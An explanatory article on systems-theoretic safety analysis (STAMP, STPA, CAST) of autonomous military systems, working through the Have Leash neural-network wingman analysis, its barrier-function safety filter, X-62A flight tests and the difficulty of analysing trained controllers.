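# Systems-theoretic accident analysis (STAMP, STPA and CAST) of autonomous and AI-enabled military systems

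## Accidents as failures of control

Systems-theoretic accident analysis is a group of engineering methods for explaining and preventing accidents. It treats safety as a problem of control. People, organisations and machines have to keep a system within certain limits, and accidents happen when they fail. The methods are based on a theory called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in papers in the early 2000s and set it out at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The two methods are STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which has four steps and is used to find hazards before an accident, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which is used to explain an accident that has already happened.

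The approach has military origins. Leveson took up the subject after an engineer at Hughes Aircraft telephoned her about "software safety" on a torpedo project. She built on System Safety, an older discipline that developed in the 1950s around military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Armed forces now have a new use for the approach in weapons and vehicles that act with no operator at the controls. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends STPA, among other methods, for planning tests of such systems.

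### Chains of failed parts

In the older model, an accident is a chain of events, each causing the next, that begins with a failed part and ends in a loss. In Leveson's example, moisture corrodes a pressurised metal tank, the weakened tank bursts, and the fragments cause damage. A designer using this model tries to interrupt the chain by coating the metal, making it thicker, or putting up a mesh screen to catch the fragments. Leveson grants that this approach works well for purely physical failures like this one.

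Two standard techniques trace how component failures lead to accidents. Fault tree analysis works from the top down. The analyst starts with an unwanted event, asks which combinations of failures would produce it, and joins them with AND and OR gates until the tree reaches basic failures whose probabilities engineers can estimate. If a weapon can release by accident only when two independent switches both fail, and each has a one in a thousand probability of failing per mission, the AND gate gives a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million per mission. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst takes each part in turn, lists the ways it can fail, and traces how each failure affects the rest of the system.

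The one-in-a-million figure accounts for broken switches, but not for the case in which both switches work and pass on a release command that nobody should have given.

An accident over northern Iraq illustrates that gap. In 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone, killing everyone aboard. The F-15s had newer, jam-resistant radios whose transmissions the Army's older sets could not make out. The fighter pilots had instructions to switch to an ordinary radio mode for aircraft with this limitation, but their list of those aircraft types omitted the Black Hawk. The helicopter pilots had also stayed on their en route frequency instead of changing to the one required inside the zone. They too were following orders, because the US commander of the operation had exempted helicopters from this rule to reduce a different danger. In Leveson's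 account, no radio broke and no pilot disobeyed an instruction about radios, yet the helicopter crews could not hear the fighters. Her full analysis goes beyond the radios to the crew of the radar aircraft that was supposed to watch over the zone, and to the levels of command above them.

In the same case, who appears to be at fault depends on how far back investigators trace the causes. The official investigators included the helicopter pilots' failure to change frequency in their chain of events and went no further back, which makes the pilots look partly at fault. Adding one earlier link, the commander's exception, gives a very different impression. The chain model provides no rule for where to stop. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, written soon after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, lists the usual stopping points: an event of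 a familiar type, a departure from a standard, the first event for which somebody knows a cure, or an explanation that is politically acceptable. Citing the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, Leveson adds that investigators also tend to stop at the operator because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human being.

Stopping a causal analysis at the wrong point can lead to more deaths. In 1972 a cargo door opened on a DC-10 in flight over Windsor, Ontario, but the pilot landed the plane. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and settled for a fix meant to keep handlers from forcing it shut. Almost two years later a cargo door opened in flight on a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

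### Safety and reliability

The chain model is based on the assumption that a system is safe if its parts do not fail. Leveson rejects this assumption by distinguishing reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but it is safe only in the desert.

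Safety and reliability can conflict, most clearly in weapons. Short of not building a nuclear bomb at all, the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make the bomb less likely to detonate on command. Unreliable behaviour can also be safe. Operators have sometimes prevented an accident by ignoring a procedure that did not fit the situation.

Leveson defines reliability relative to requirements, so safety could count as a kind of reliability if engineers wrote "harms no bystanders" into the requirements. A system that harmed bystanders would then fail to meet them. The older techniques would still be insufficient, because inspecting the parts one by one does not show what the requirement is or which parts must act together to meet it.

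Systems theorists call safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and has no meaning for a part taken alone. An engineer can establish how reliable a valve is by testing it, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Leveson says the same of software and calls it misguided to assign a safety level to a program in isolation from a particular use. On this view, nobody can certify a target-recognition program as safe in general, because its safety can be judged only for a given weapon, in a given place, with given people in command of it.

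### Constraints and the control structure

STAMP explains an accident by the safety constraint that was broken rather than the part that failed. A loss is an outcome that those responsible for the system will not accept, such as a death, a destroyed aircraft or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some conditions in its environment. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must meet to avoid a hazard. One of Leveson's examples is that pilots in a combat zone must always be able to tell whether a potential target is hostile or friendly. In the Black Hawk case, the loss was the death of the people aboard, and the hazard was that two armed fighters were close to friendly aircraft that the fighter pilots could not identify.

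Each constraint needs a control to enforce it, which can be passive or active. Passive controls work simply by being there. If the circuit for a high-voltage outlet runs through the door in front of it, opening the door cuts the power. Active controls must detect a dangerous condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before the loss occurs. A computer that monitors a door sensor and commands the power to shut off is an active control, and it can fail in ways that the door circuit cannot. Designers often have good reasons to prefer active control, including lower weight, greater flexibility and the ability to operate at a distance. But Leveson argues that software also frees them from the physical limits that used to keep designs simple enough to understand.

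The people, organisations and machines that enforce constraints form a control structure, which analysts draw as a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller issues commands to the level below and receives feedback from it. Leveson's general form runs from the legislature at the top through government agencies, company management, project or operations managers, human operators and automated controllers to the physical process at the bottom. There are two such hierarchies, one for developing the system and one for operating it. Information has to pass between them because the developers' assumptions about how people will use the system hold only while users know and respect them. A level can set objectives instead of giving detailed orders, provided that it gets enough feedback to know whether the objectives are being met.

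In this analysis, no single event started the Black Hawk accident. Whoever compiled the list of aircraft types was exercising control, and so was the commander who granted the exception on frequencies. The Air Force had modernised its radios but the Army had not. Leveson, following another researcher, calls this asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a control structure changes and the parts that depend on it do not. The F-15 pilots could have used the older radio mode for Black Hawks, as they already did for other friendly aircraft, if a higher level of the control structure had told them to.

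### The wrong picture of the process

In control theory, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of it. This process model is the controller's working description of the process. It is a mental model in a person and a set of stored values and rules in a machine. A thermostat's model needs little more than the current temperature, the desired temperature, and the fact that heating raises the first towards the second. An air traffic controller needs a far larger model, but both contain the same kinds of information: the current state of the process, the required relations among its variables, and the ways its state can change.

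A controller chooses its commands from this model, since it has no other access to the process. That is why Leveson gives wrong process models such a central place among the causes of accidents. When the model and the process come apart, a controller with sound rules and working hardware will issue a command that suits a situation that does not exist. The mismatch can show itself in four ways:

- the controller gives an unsafe command;
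- it withholds a command that safety requires;
- it gives a suitable command too early or too late;
- it stops a command too soon or applies it for too long.

Each of these is an unsafe control action (UCA), and STPA consists in large part of a search for them.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander fits this pattern closely. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software interpreted these signals as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both met their specifications, and the spacecraft was destroyed only because one value in the software's process model, "landed", was wrong.

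Process models can go wrong because the feedback is poor. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had an indication that a valve had moved as commanded, but the indicator showed the electrical supply to the valve, not its position. Models can also be wrong from the start, and at more than one level at once. The launch of a Milstar, a US military communications satellite, failed because of a typing error in the data that the launch vehicle's computer used to calculate steering commands. Leveson counts those data as part of the software's process model. The developers' own model was also faulty, since each believed that someone else was testing the software with the actual data when nobody was.

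She also recognizes other causes of accidents. Controllers can have bad rules, receive bad orders from above or conflict with one another, and the parts that carry out a command can break. But when nothing broke, she says, analysts can usually explain the accident by a wrong process model. She supports this claim with cases chosen to illustrate her accident model, which cannot establish how common the pattern is. The mechanism is still clear enough, and friendly fire fits it well. The F-15 pilots mistook friendly helicopters for hostile ones and acted on that belief.

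### Automation, autonomy and machine learning

The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence (AI), though people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. A machine is autonomous when someone has delegated to it a task that it can carry out without external control. AI is a means of doing such tasks, and covers any ability of machines to do what normally requires human intelligence. Machine learning is the subset of AI in which machines learn from data without explicit programming. The guidebook excludes from its scope automatic systems without complex rules and the automation of tasks in systems that humans operate.

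An aircraft can therefore be autonomous while running entirely on hand-written rules, and a program trained on millions of images can be AI without being autonomous. The Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

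The human's role also varies. A human "in the loop" approves or rejects the machine's recommendations, a human "on the loop" monitors the machine and intervenes when necessary, and a system with the human "out of the loop" runs without oversight. One system may switch among all three arrangements. In STAMP, each switch changes the control structure because it changes who issues which commands and what feedback they need to do so safely.

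A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience rather than from written rules. It can sit at several places in a control loop. The Department gives the example of an autonomous ground vehicle. A learned vision program interprets the camera images, and the route planner may be older, rule-based AI. Another AI component combines the two outputs and decides when to brake, steer or signal.

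When a learned component does the sensing, as the vision program does, it supplies feedback to a controller, and a wrong label becomes an error in that controller's process model. The controller may then do something dangerous even though its rules are sound, much as the Mars lander did. If the component that brakes and steers is also trained, the controller itself is a learned component. Its process model, so far as it has one, is then stored in numbers set by training, which an engineer cannot simply read as she would read a variable named "landed".

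Machine learning can also be used in systems that advise a human controller. A decision-support system recommends a target or a plan, and a person issues the command. That person remains the controller and uses the recommendation, among other information, to form their mental model of the battlefield. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that do not physically act. An analyst using STAMP has no reason to exclude them, because wrong advice can have physical effects when someone acts on it.

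## How STPA works, shown on a neural-network wingman aircraft

STPA turns the ideas of STAMP into a procedure that engineers can follow while a system is still a design. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give directions for using it on real projects, and Thomas (2020) lays it out in four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system.
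2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Identify the loss scenarios that would bring those actions about.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and several partners carried out all four steps on a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash". *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the test and gives the resulting tables. In Have Leash, a neural network flies a wingman aircraft from a distance into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, a manoeuvre called a rejoin. The rejoin succeeds once the wingman has stayed close enough to its assigned point for long enough.

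Engineers train the neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions over thousands to millions of simulated interactions and receives rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones. Training produces a policy, which maps the state of the two aircraft to commands for the wingman.

The team wanted safety requirements before anyone built the system, because testing alone could not provide enough evidence that the network was safe. Hobbs and colleagues write that traditional verification might take hundreds of billions of hours. They cite a study of how many miles driverless cars would have to cover, so the figure is only a rough guide for aircraft, but no flight test programme comes close to that many hours.

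### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The analysis starts from five losses, which Hobbs and colleagues call accidents:

- a person dies or suffers injury;
- property on the ground suffers damage;
- an aircraft suffers damage or destruction;
- an aircraft faces the consequences of entering prohibited airspace;
- the mission does not achieve its goals.

The last loss affects safety as well as cost, because if a flight fails to collect its data, pilots have to repeat it and take the same risks again.

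From these losses the team derived six hazards and paired each with a safety constraint.

| Hazard | Safety constraint | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| H1. The aircraft comes closer than the minimum separation to another aircraft or to terrain. | Keep the minimum separation from other aircraft and objects. | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
| H2. The aircraft loses control. | Maintain control. | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
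| H3. The aircraft leaves the allowed airspace. | Stay in the allowed airspace. | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage, airspace consequences |
| H4. The aircraft manoeuvres so aggressively that it harms the pilot or exceeds structural limits. | Stay within the limits of the pilot and the structure. | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
| H5. The aircraft does not keep its data until someone can offload them. | Store the data until then. | Failed mission |
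| H6. The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations. | Carry them out. | Failed mission |

The first three hazards came from earlier analyses of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together. The fourth came from an automatic system that pulls fighters up before they hit the ground. Its designers required that a rescue must not hurt the pilot or the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues added the last two. H6 greatly affects the rest of the analysis because it makes excessive caution a hazard too, for example when a monitor protects the aircraft but stops the test so often that the mission fails.

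Some conditions did not fit the table. A wingman that passes quickly through the lead's jet wash may come to no harm, but one that lingers there suffers wear and may lose control. For such cases the team introduced soft safety constraints, which are desirable but which no machine strictly enforces. There are four:

- Within 500 feet of the lead, measured horizontally, the wingman should stay behind it, with its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail.
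- Within 500 feet it should fly no higher than the lead, so that the pilot on board can keep the lead in sight.
- Between 100 and 300 feet it should avoid abrupt manoeuvres towards the lead and close at less than 10 feet per second.
- It should stay 50 feet away from the path that the lead has flown in the past 60 seconds, which is a simplified stand-in for the jet wash.

Engineers use these constraints to train the network towards safer behaviour, and a human pilot watches for violations in flight. The constraints are soft because the danger grows with time, but none of the formulas that define them sets a time limit, so the pilot has to judge how long is too long.

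### Step 2: the control structure

Hobbs and colleagues draw the control structure at two levels. The upper level contains the ground station, the lead, the wingman and any other aircraft nearby. The ground station is at the top, and its test conductor watches data from the aircraft and talks to the pilots. The lead comes next because its pilot would command the wingman in real operations. In the test, the lead only flies a planned path and transmits its position, and a test engineer aboard the wingman selects the formation points on the lead's behalf.

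The wingman is at the bottom. It carries a safety pilot, who flies it to the test range and can take control at any time. The ground station, the lead and the wingman can each stop the test, but the safety pilot has the final say because he or she should have the lead in sight throughout. For this reason, the team placed the three slightly offset in its diagram. Two controllers at the same level can indicate a design flaw if nothing determines whose orders take priority when they conflict.

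The lower level shows the inside of the wingman. A command travels through it as follows:

1. The airframe's sensors report the positions and motion of both aircraft to the neural network, the monitors and the crew.
2. The network computes the pitch, roll, yaw and speed that it would command.
3. A run-time assurance filter receives this desired command. If the command would keep the wingman clear of the lead and inside the geofence, a boundary that the aircraft must not cross, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest safe command.
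4. A control selector, which is a switch, sends either the filtered command or the safety pilot's command to the airframe.

An envelope protection monitor operates the switch. It selects the safety pilot when the aircraft exceeds preset flight limits or when the pilot asks for control.

Drawing and analysing this structure changed the design. The team found that the design needed six more signals inside the wingman. One shows the crew the state of the neural network, another warns them when the selector stops receiving commands, and two carry data to the recorder. The remaining two let the crew adjust the filter and the network. The team also noticed that someone could set a geofence when the wingman was already too close to avoid crossing it. After debating where to catch this error, the team decided that the crew's interface should check the geofence values before they reach the filter.

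### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analysts next check each signal in the diagram under the four headings for unsafe control actions: provided, not provided, wrong timing and wrong duration.

A well-formed UCA names the controller, the command, the type of error, the context and the hazard that follows. The context is essential, because hardly any command is dangerous in itself. A left turn is unsafe only if something is on the left. Several of the Have Leash UCAs, slightly reworded, are:

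- The neural network provides a command that would bring the wingman too close to the lead (H1), make it lose control (H2), take it across the geofence (H3), harm the pilot or aircraft (H4), or exceed the envelope monitor's limits and so end the test early (H6).
- The filter does not provide a command to the selector when the wingman needs one to keep its separation (H1) or to stay inside the geofence (H3).
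- The filter provides such a command too late (H1, H3).
- The envelope monitor does not tell the selector to switch, although the pilot has asked for control or the aircraft has broken a safety limit (H1, H2, H3, H4).
- The safety pilot takes control too early, while the network and the filter are still flying safely, and so cuts the test short (H6).

The tables cover the four types unevenly. Errors of duration appear only for voice messages, as when the lead's pilot talks for so long that necessary information cannot get through. No entry covers a filter that stops its correction before the danger has passed, or one that holds the wingman back long afterward. Both errors are plausible for a device meant to intervene only temporarily. Hobbs and colleagues describe the tables as work in progress, and the four headings help a reader to see gaps such as this one.

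The Have Leash team also applies the headings to feedback. One of its UCAs is that the airframe provides a wrong estimate of its state, which the network and the filter then act on. Because the airframe makes no decisions, Leveson's scheme would treat the wrong estimate as a possible cause of another component's unsafe command. The Have Leash approach lets the team check every arrow in the diagram in the same way, but it makes the analysis longer, because one sensor error can appear both as a UCA and as a cause of several others.

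### Step 4: loss scenarios and requirements

A loss scenario explains how a UCA could occur, and each scenario leads to a requirement for the design, the training or the crew. The tables list only one scenario for the neural network's unsafe command, in which the training did not take safety constraints into account. The requirement is to train the network with penalties for breaking the soft constraints and the envelope monitor's limits, with the safety filter running, or with both. The planned test would compare networks trained with and without the filter.

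The filter's unsafe commands have many more scenarios. The tables list nine ways the filter could send the selector a command that leads to one of the first four hazards. In one, the filter receives a wrong position report and calculates correctly from it, but the lead aircraft is somewhere else. The team therefore requires the filter to compare each input with recent history and with what the aircraft can physically do, and to report to the safety pilot that it has failed if an input makes no sense. In another scenario, the filter sends a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots, so the requirement fixes the units and the format. In a third, someone types in the wrong separation distance, so the interface must make the units obvious and check that the value is reasonable. In all three, the filter itself still works, but it uses a wrong process model or sends a correct number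 that the next device misreads.

The filter can also fail to provide a command at all. In one scenario, the pilot or the engineer switches the filter off in flight and switches it back on when the wingman is already too close to the lead. No part has failed and both settings are legitimate, but the filter now starts from a state from which there may be no safe way to recover. The interface must therefore check separation and geofence while the filter is off, and warn the crew before they turn it on again. According to the tables, a command can come too late because the filter's clock drifts apart from the selector's or because the calculation takes longer than its time slot. The remedies are a common clock and a filter that needs only part of the slot.

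Finding causal scenarios is the least mechanical part of the method. Hobbs and colleagues say the traditional literature does not formally define a causal scenario. They started from 14 situations that experts had named in interviews, such as a loss of satellite navigation or a distracted pilot. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, has since proposed a more formal process, partly to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps.

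The published requirements show why such help is welcome. The tables contain 42 numbered requirements for what the lead transmits to the wingman and only five for what the neural network sends to the filter. The lead's signal has so many because the analysts went through position, orientation, airspeed, fuel and other variables one at a time, asking what would happen if each value were wrong or missing. They treated the network's command to the filter as a single item, and the diagram shows nothing inside the network for them to examine. The number of requirements depends on how finely the analysts divide a signal and is a poor indicator of where the danger lies.

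Many of the 42 requirements are also near copies. They call for a "reasonableness check" and an "appropriate contingency plan" without specifying either, although the team concedes that writing the contingency plans is a substantial task. Copying has also introduced at least one error: the requirement for the lead's fuel has an unreasonable fuel reading reported as an invalid orientation rate, and the same wording recurs for airspeed, acceleration and wind. An engineer who implemented it literally would give the wingman false information about the lead, which is the kind of fault the analysis is meant to prevent.

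### The mathematics of the safety filter

Run-time assurance enforces the safety constraints during flight. A device independent of the network keeps the aircraft within limits, so the network's designers can concentrate on performance. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two ways of intervening. A Simplex system switches from the primary controller to a backup. An active set invariance filter keeps the primary controller in place and gradually modifies its command as the aircraft approaches a limit. The Have Leash filter modifies commands gradually, while the envelope monitor switches controllers.

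At each moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

u_act = the u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, M

Here x is the state of the system (the positions and motion of the aircraft). The neural network produces the desired command u_des, u stands for any command the filter could send, and u_act is the one it does send. ‖u_des − u‖² is the squared distance between u_des and u, which is the sum of the squared differences between their components. The M conditions BCᵢ are the barrier constraints. The filter sends the command closest to the network's among those that satisfy every barrier constraint. If the network's own command satisfies them all, the distance is zero and the filter sends that command unchanged.

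Designers build a barrier constraint in stages. They begin with a function φᵢ(x) that is zero or positive whenever the aircraft meets the constraint now, such as the present distance to the lead minus the minimum distance. That is not enough, because a wingman can be at a permitted distance and closing too fast to stop. So they look for a second function, hᵢ(x), that is zero or positive only in states from which some available command can keep the constraint satisfied from then on. The states in which every hᵢ is zero or positive form the safe set. The barrier constraint must keep the aircraft inside it:

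BCᵢ(x, u) = L_f hᵢ(x) + L_g hᵢ(x) u + α(hᵢ(x))

The first two terms add up to the rate of change of hᵢ. The aircraft moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f is the part that happens without any control input, and g determines the effect of the command u. L_f hᵢ is the rate at which hᵢ changes without control, and L_g hᵢ is the amount each unit of control adds to that rate. The last term, α, is an increasing function that is zero when hᵢ is zero. hᵢ is therefore allowed to fall quickly far inside the safe set, where α is large, but not at all at the edge, where α is zero.

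A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how the filter works. Suppose the lead flies straight at constant speed, and the wingman, directly behind it, must stay at least 500 feet away. Let p be the gap in feet, v the wingman's closing speed in feet per second, and u its braking, which can reach 10 feet per second squared.

At a gap of 600 feet and a closing speed of 60, the simple function gives φ = 600 − 500 = 100, which looks safe. But the wingman needs v²/(2 × 10) = 3,600/20 = 180 feet to stop closing, and will end up 420 feet from the lead even under full braking. The proper function subtracts the stopping distance:

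h = p − 500 − v²/20

At 600 feet this gives −80, so the aircraft is already outside the safe set. At 800 feet it gives 800 − 500 − 180 = 120, and there is still time. The gap shrinks by v each second and braking shortens the stopping distance, so h changes at the rate −v + (v/10)u, or −60 + 6u. If the designer chooses α(h) = 0.2h, then α is 24, and the barrier constraint is

−60 + 6u + 24 ≥ 0, which means u ≥ 6.

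If the network commands braking of 2, the filter sends 6, the nearest permitted value, but it passes a command of 8 through unchanged. At 680 feet, with the closing speed still at 60, h is zero and the constraint becomes u ≥ 10, which is full braking. At 600 feet, satisfying the constraint would take braking of more than 12, which exceeds the maximum of 10. This happens after a careless restart of the filter, which is why the requirements include alerting the pilot when the filter cannot find a safe command.

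The proof is about equations, so its value in flight depends on how well they describe the aircraft. The braking limit was easy to include in this example, but such limits are hard to include for a real aeroplane with several controls. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, designed filters for the same two tasks as Have Leash and tested them in simulation. They warn that clipping the filter's output to what the aircraft can do loses the formal guarantee. They tuned their filters so that the commands stayed within reasonable bounds in the simulations, which is a weaker assurance than a proof. They also assume that the angles at which the air meets the aircraft are negligible.

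### Three layers of protection

The filter is one of three protections in Have Leash, and it handles collisions and the geofence. The envelope monitor, part of the test aircraft's existing equipment, tracks measurements such as speed, load factor and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). It limits experiments to a smaller range of flight than the aircraft can handle, which gives the safety pilot room to recover. The safety pilot is the third protection, watching the soft constraints and backing up the filter.

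These layers can work against each other. A hard turn away from the lead may satisfy the filter but exceed the monitor's limits, in which case the monitor would hand control to the pilot in the middle of an avoidance manoeuvre. The team therefore requires the filter to stay within the monitor's limits, but gentler manoeuvres need more room. In the example above, halving the maximum braking from 10 to 5 doubles the stopping distance from 180 to 360 feet, so the filter has to intervene earlier and more often. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how much buffer the design needs between the two sets of limits. They also ask the designers to decide what rates of missed dangers and false alarms are acceptable.

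The filter has no information about jet wash, so a command that avoids a collision may steer the wingman into the wash. Under the requirements, the safety pilot is told about this limitation and decides whether to step in. The pilot could step in too readily and end the test unnecessarily, or trust the filter too long and possibly act too late. The team's remedy is to brief the pilots on the limits of both machines before every flight.

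The layers are also not fully independent. The pilot's request for control goes through the envelope monitor, so a fault in the monitor could stop the pilot from taking over, which is the last protection. The tables therefore require a faulty monitor to default to pilot control and inform the pilot of the fault. The network, the filter and the monitor all use state reports from the same airframe, so one bad sensor can give all three wrong data at once. Only the crew have another source of information, since they can look out of the window. A redundancy argument that multiplied the small failure probabilities of three protections would miss both dependencies.

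### The assumptions behind the analysis

A small team could finish this analysis because it kept the test simple. The main assumptions are:

- The flight takes place by day and in good visibility, between a fixed minimum and maximum altitude that rules out hitting the ground.
- Two aircraft fly in formation, and no others are close except a photographic aircraft at a safe distance.
- The lead flies a planned manoeuvre and deviates from it only within bounds.
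- No enemy interferes.
- The team has planned every scenario and tried it in simulation first.
- A safety pilot is aboard the wingman and takes over if anything unforeseen occurs.

The test would also build up in stages. At first, the lead aircraft could be simulated by a computer or flown by a pilot in a ground simulator. The wingman would receive the lead's position as if it were real, but a mistake could not cause a collision between them. The crew would test the filter with a simple scripted controller before connecting the neural network.

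Most of these restrictions are normal for a first flight, and an operational system could relax them one by one. The safety pilot is harder to remove, because four of the nine requirements for the control selector rely on that pilot to fly the aircraft, supervise it or receive control after a fault. An uncrewed wingman would need an alternative to the pilot for each of the four. The analysis also assumes that somebody in the two cockpits or on the ground will notice if conditions leave the foreseeable range. If nobody noticed, the rule that the pilots then take over would not be applied.

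### What the X-62A has flown

Hobbs and colleagues proposed two possible test aircraft, a modified Learjet and the X-62A VISTA. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out new flight controls, and it has since flown with several learned controllers. AI agents from two programmes piloted it through fighter manoeuvres in 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. The agents flew it for more than 17 hours in total (ASDNews, *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power*, 2023). In 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot (El Cronista, *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*). On 2 May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the front seat while the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp,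 *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024).

A safety filter from the same mathematical family flew on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot in the place of the neural network. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test points in five flights, in some of which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Their filter does not solve an optimisation problem. It mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, in proportions that depend on how close the aircraft is to the edge of its safe set:

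command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 well inside the safe set and reaches 1 at the edge. This weighting is easier to compute than the Have Leash filter, and the pilot keeps partial control until the aircraft reaches the edge. Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, and the aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both.

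Their test of load factor, the force in multiples of gravity that the pilot feels, shows more about the limits of the mathematics. The permitted range was 0.2 to 4 g. In the simplified model, the aircraft stays within this range as long as the command does. The filter kept the command within the range, but the real aircraft responded with a delay and overshot the limits by fractions of a g. Such an overshoot is harmless if the designers have left a margin.

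Flights with learned controllers have become more demanding in 2026. On 23 February, Lockheed Martin announced that an agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition. Defence Industry Europe adds that students at the Test Pilot School commented on algorithms that measure how closely the real flights matched the simulated ones. Such algorithms could supply feedback missing from the Have Leash diagram by signalling that the network has encountered conditions unlike those it trained in.

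In April an agent used a live infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a real T-38 jet, whereas earlier tests had typically fed the agent's aircraft simulated sensor data, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. The count comes from the company that built the agent, and it is small for safety evidence. Even if every attempt succeeded and the attempts were independent, 27 successes would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of about one in ten.

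A second programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, came closer to the combination that Hobbs and colleagues had analysed. Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how testers put an outside supplier's autonomous agent on the aircraft and evaluated safety rules that stop autonomous vehicles from exceeding user-set limits. New Atlas notes that a human safety pilot was aboard for these X-62A flights, and The Aviationist (2026) describes the same arrangement for the missile-evasion tests, with pilots ready to disengage the agent.

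## What changes when a controller has been trained, not programmed

The Have Leash tables list nine ways in which the safety filter could send a dangerous command, but only one for the neural network. This difference does not show that the network is safer. An analyst can ask what would happen if each of the equations, units and settings that engineers wrote for the filter were wrong, but has no such list for the network because nobody wrote its rules. Researchers have proposed several ways to address this problem, and they disagree about how much of STPA has to change.

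### What the analyst cannot read

In STPA, a controller has a process model and a control algorithm, which is its rule for choosing commands. In a conventional program the two are separate, and an engineer can read both. In the Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, the value for "landed" was part of the process model, and the rule for shutting off the engines was part of the control algorithm. A policy trained by reinforcement learning maps observations directly to commands, and the same numbers serve as both process model and control algorithm. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues argue in *RL-STPA* (2026) that this makes it difficult to isolate the decision behind any particular command. Analysts need to isolate that decision in Step 4 of STPA, where they work out why an unsafe command would occur.

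A trained controller's inputs also make it harder to define the context that every UCA needs. For a programmed controller, the analyst can build contexts from the few variables in its rules, but a network may take in a whole camera image. Even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256^10,000 possible values, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Analysts can still describe a context in ordinary words, such as "when the lead is closer than 500 feet", but they cannot be sure that the network sorts situations in the same way. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a program for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. An analyst would have written the context as "a bear is in view", which would not have matched the feature the program used.

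The network also lacks the written specification that an ordinary component can be checked against. The National Academies point out that the training examples serve as a learned component's specification, and that they are always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the right response to an input between two training examples lies between the responses those examples teach.

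A fault can therefore exist long before the machine operates. The National Academies describe three ways in which the situations a system meets can come to differ from those it trained on:

- The training data may not cover all the conditions in which people intend to use it.
- The data may come from a simulator that differs from reality.
- Conditions that were rare in training may become common. Learning keeps the average error low by accepting more errors on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases stop being rare.

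A vehicle detector trained mostly on peacetime traffic could run into the last of these on the first day of a war.

### What 31 earlier studies examined

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed how analysts had applied STPA to such systems. Their keyword search found 144 papers. They dropped 85 that mentioned STPA only in passing and, after closer reading, kept 31, published between 2015 and 2023. Road vehicles were the most common subject. The others included ships, drones, mobile robots, an automatic crane and a smart television, but no weapons. The search terms also matched papers on robots and autonomous systems in general, so some of the 31 may have little to do with training.

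Fourteen of the studies used STPA without changes. Most of the other 17 combined it with another technique, such as fault trees, or extended it to security or privacy, and one tried it with ChatGPT. Few of these changes related to learning itself.

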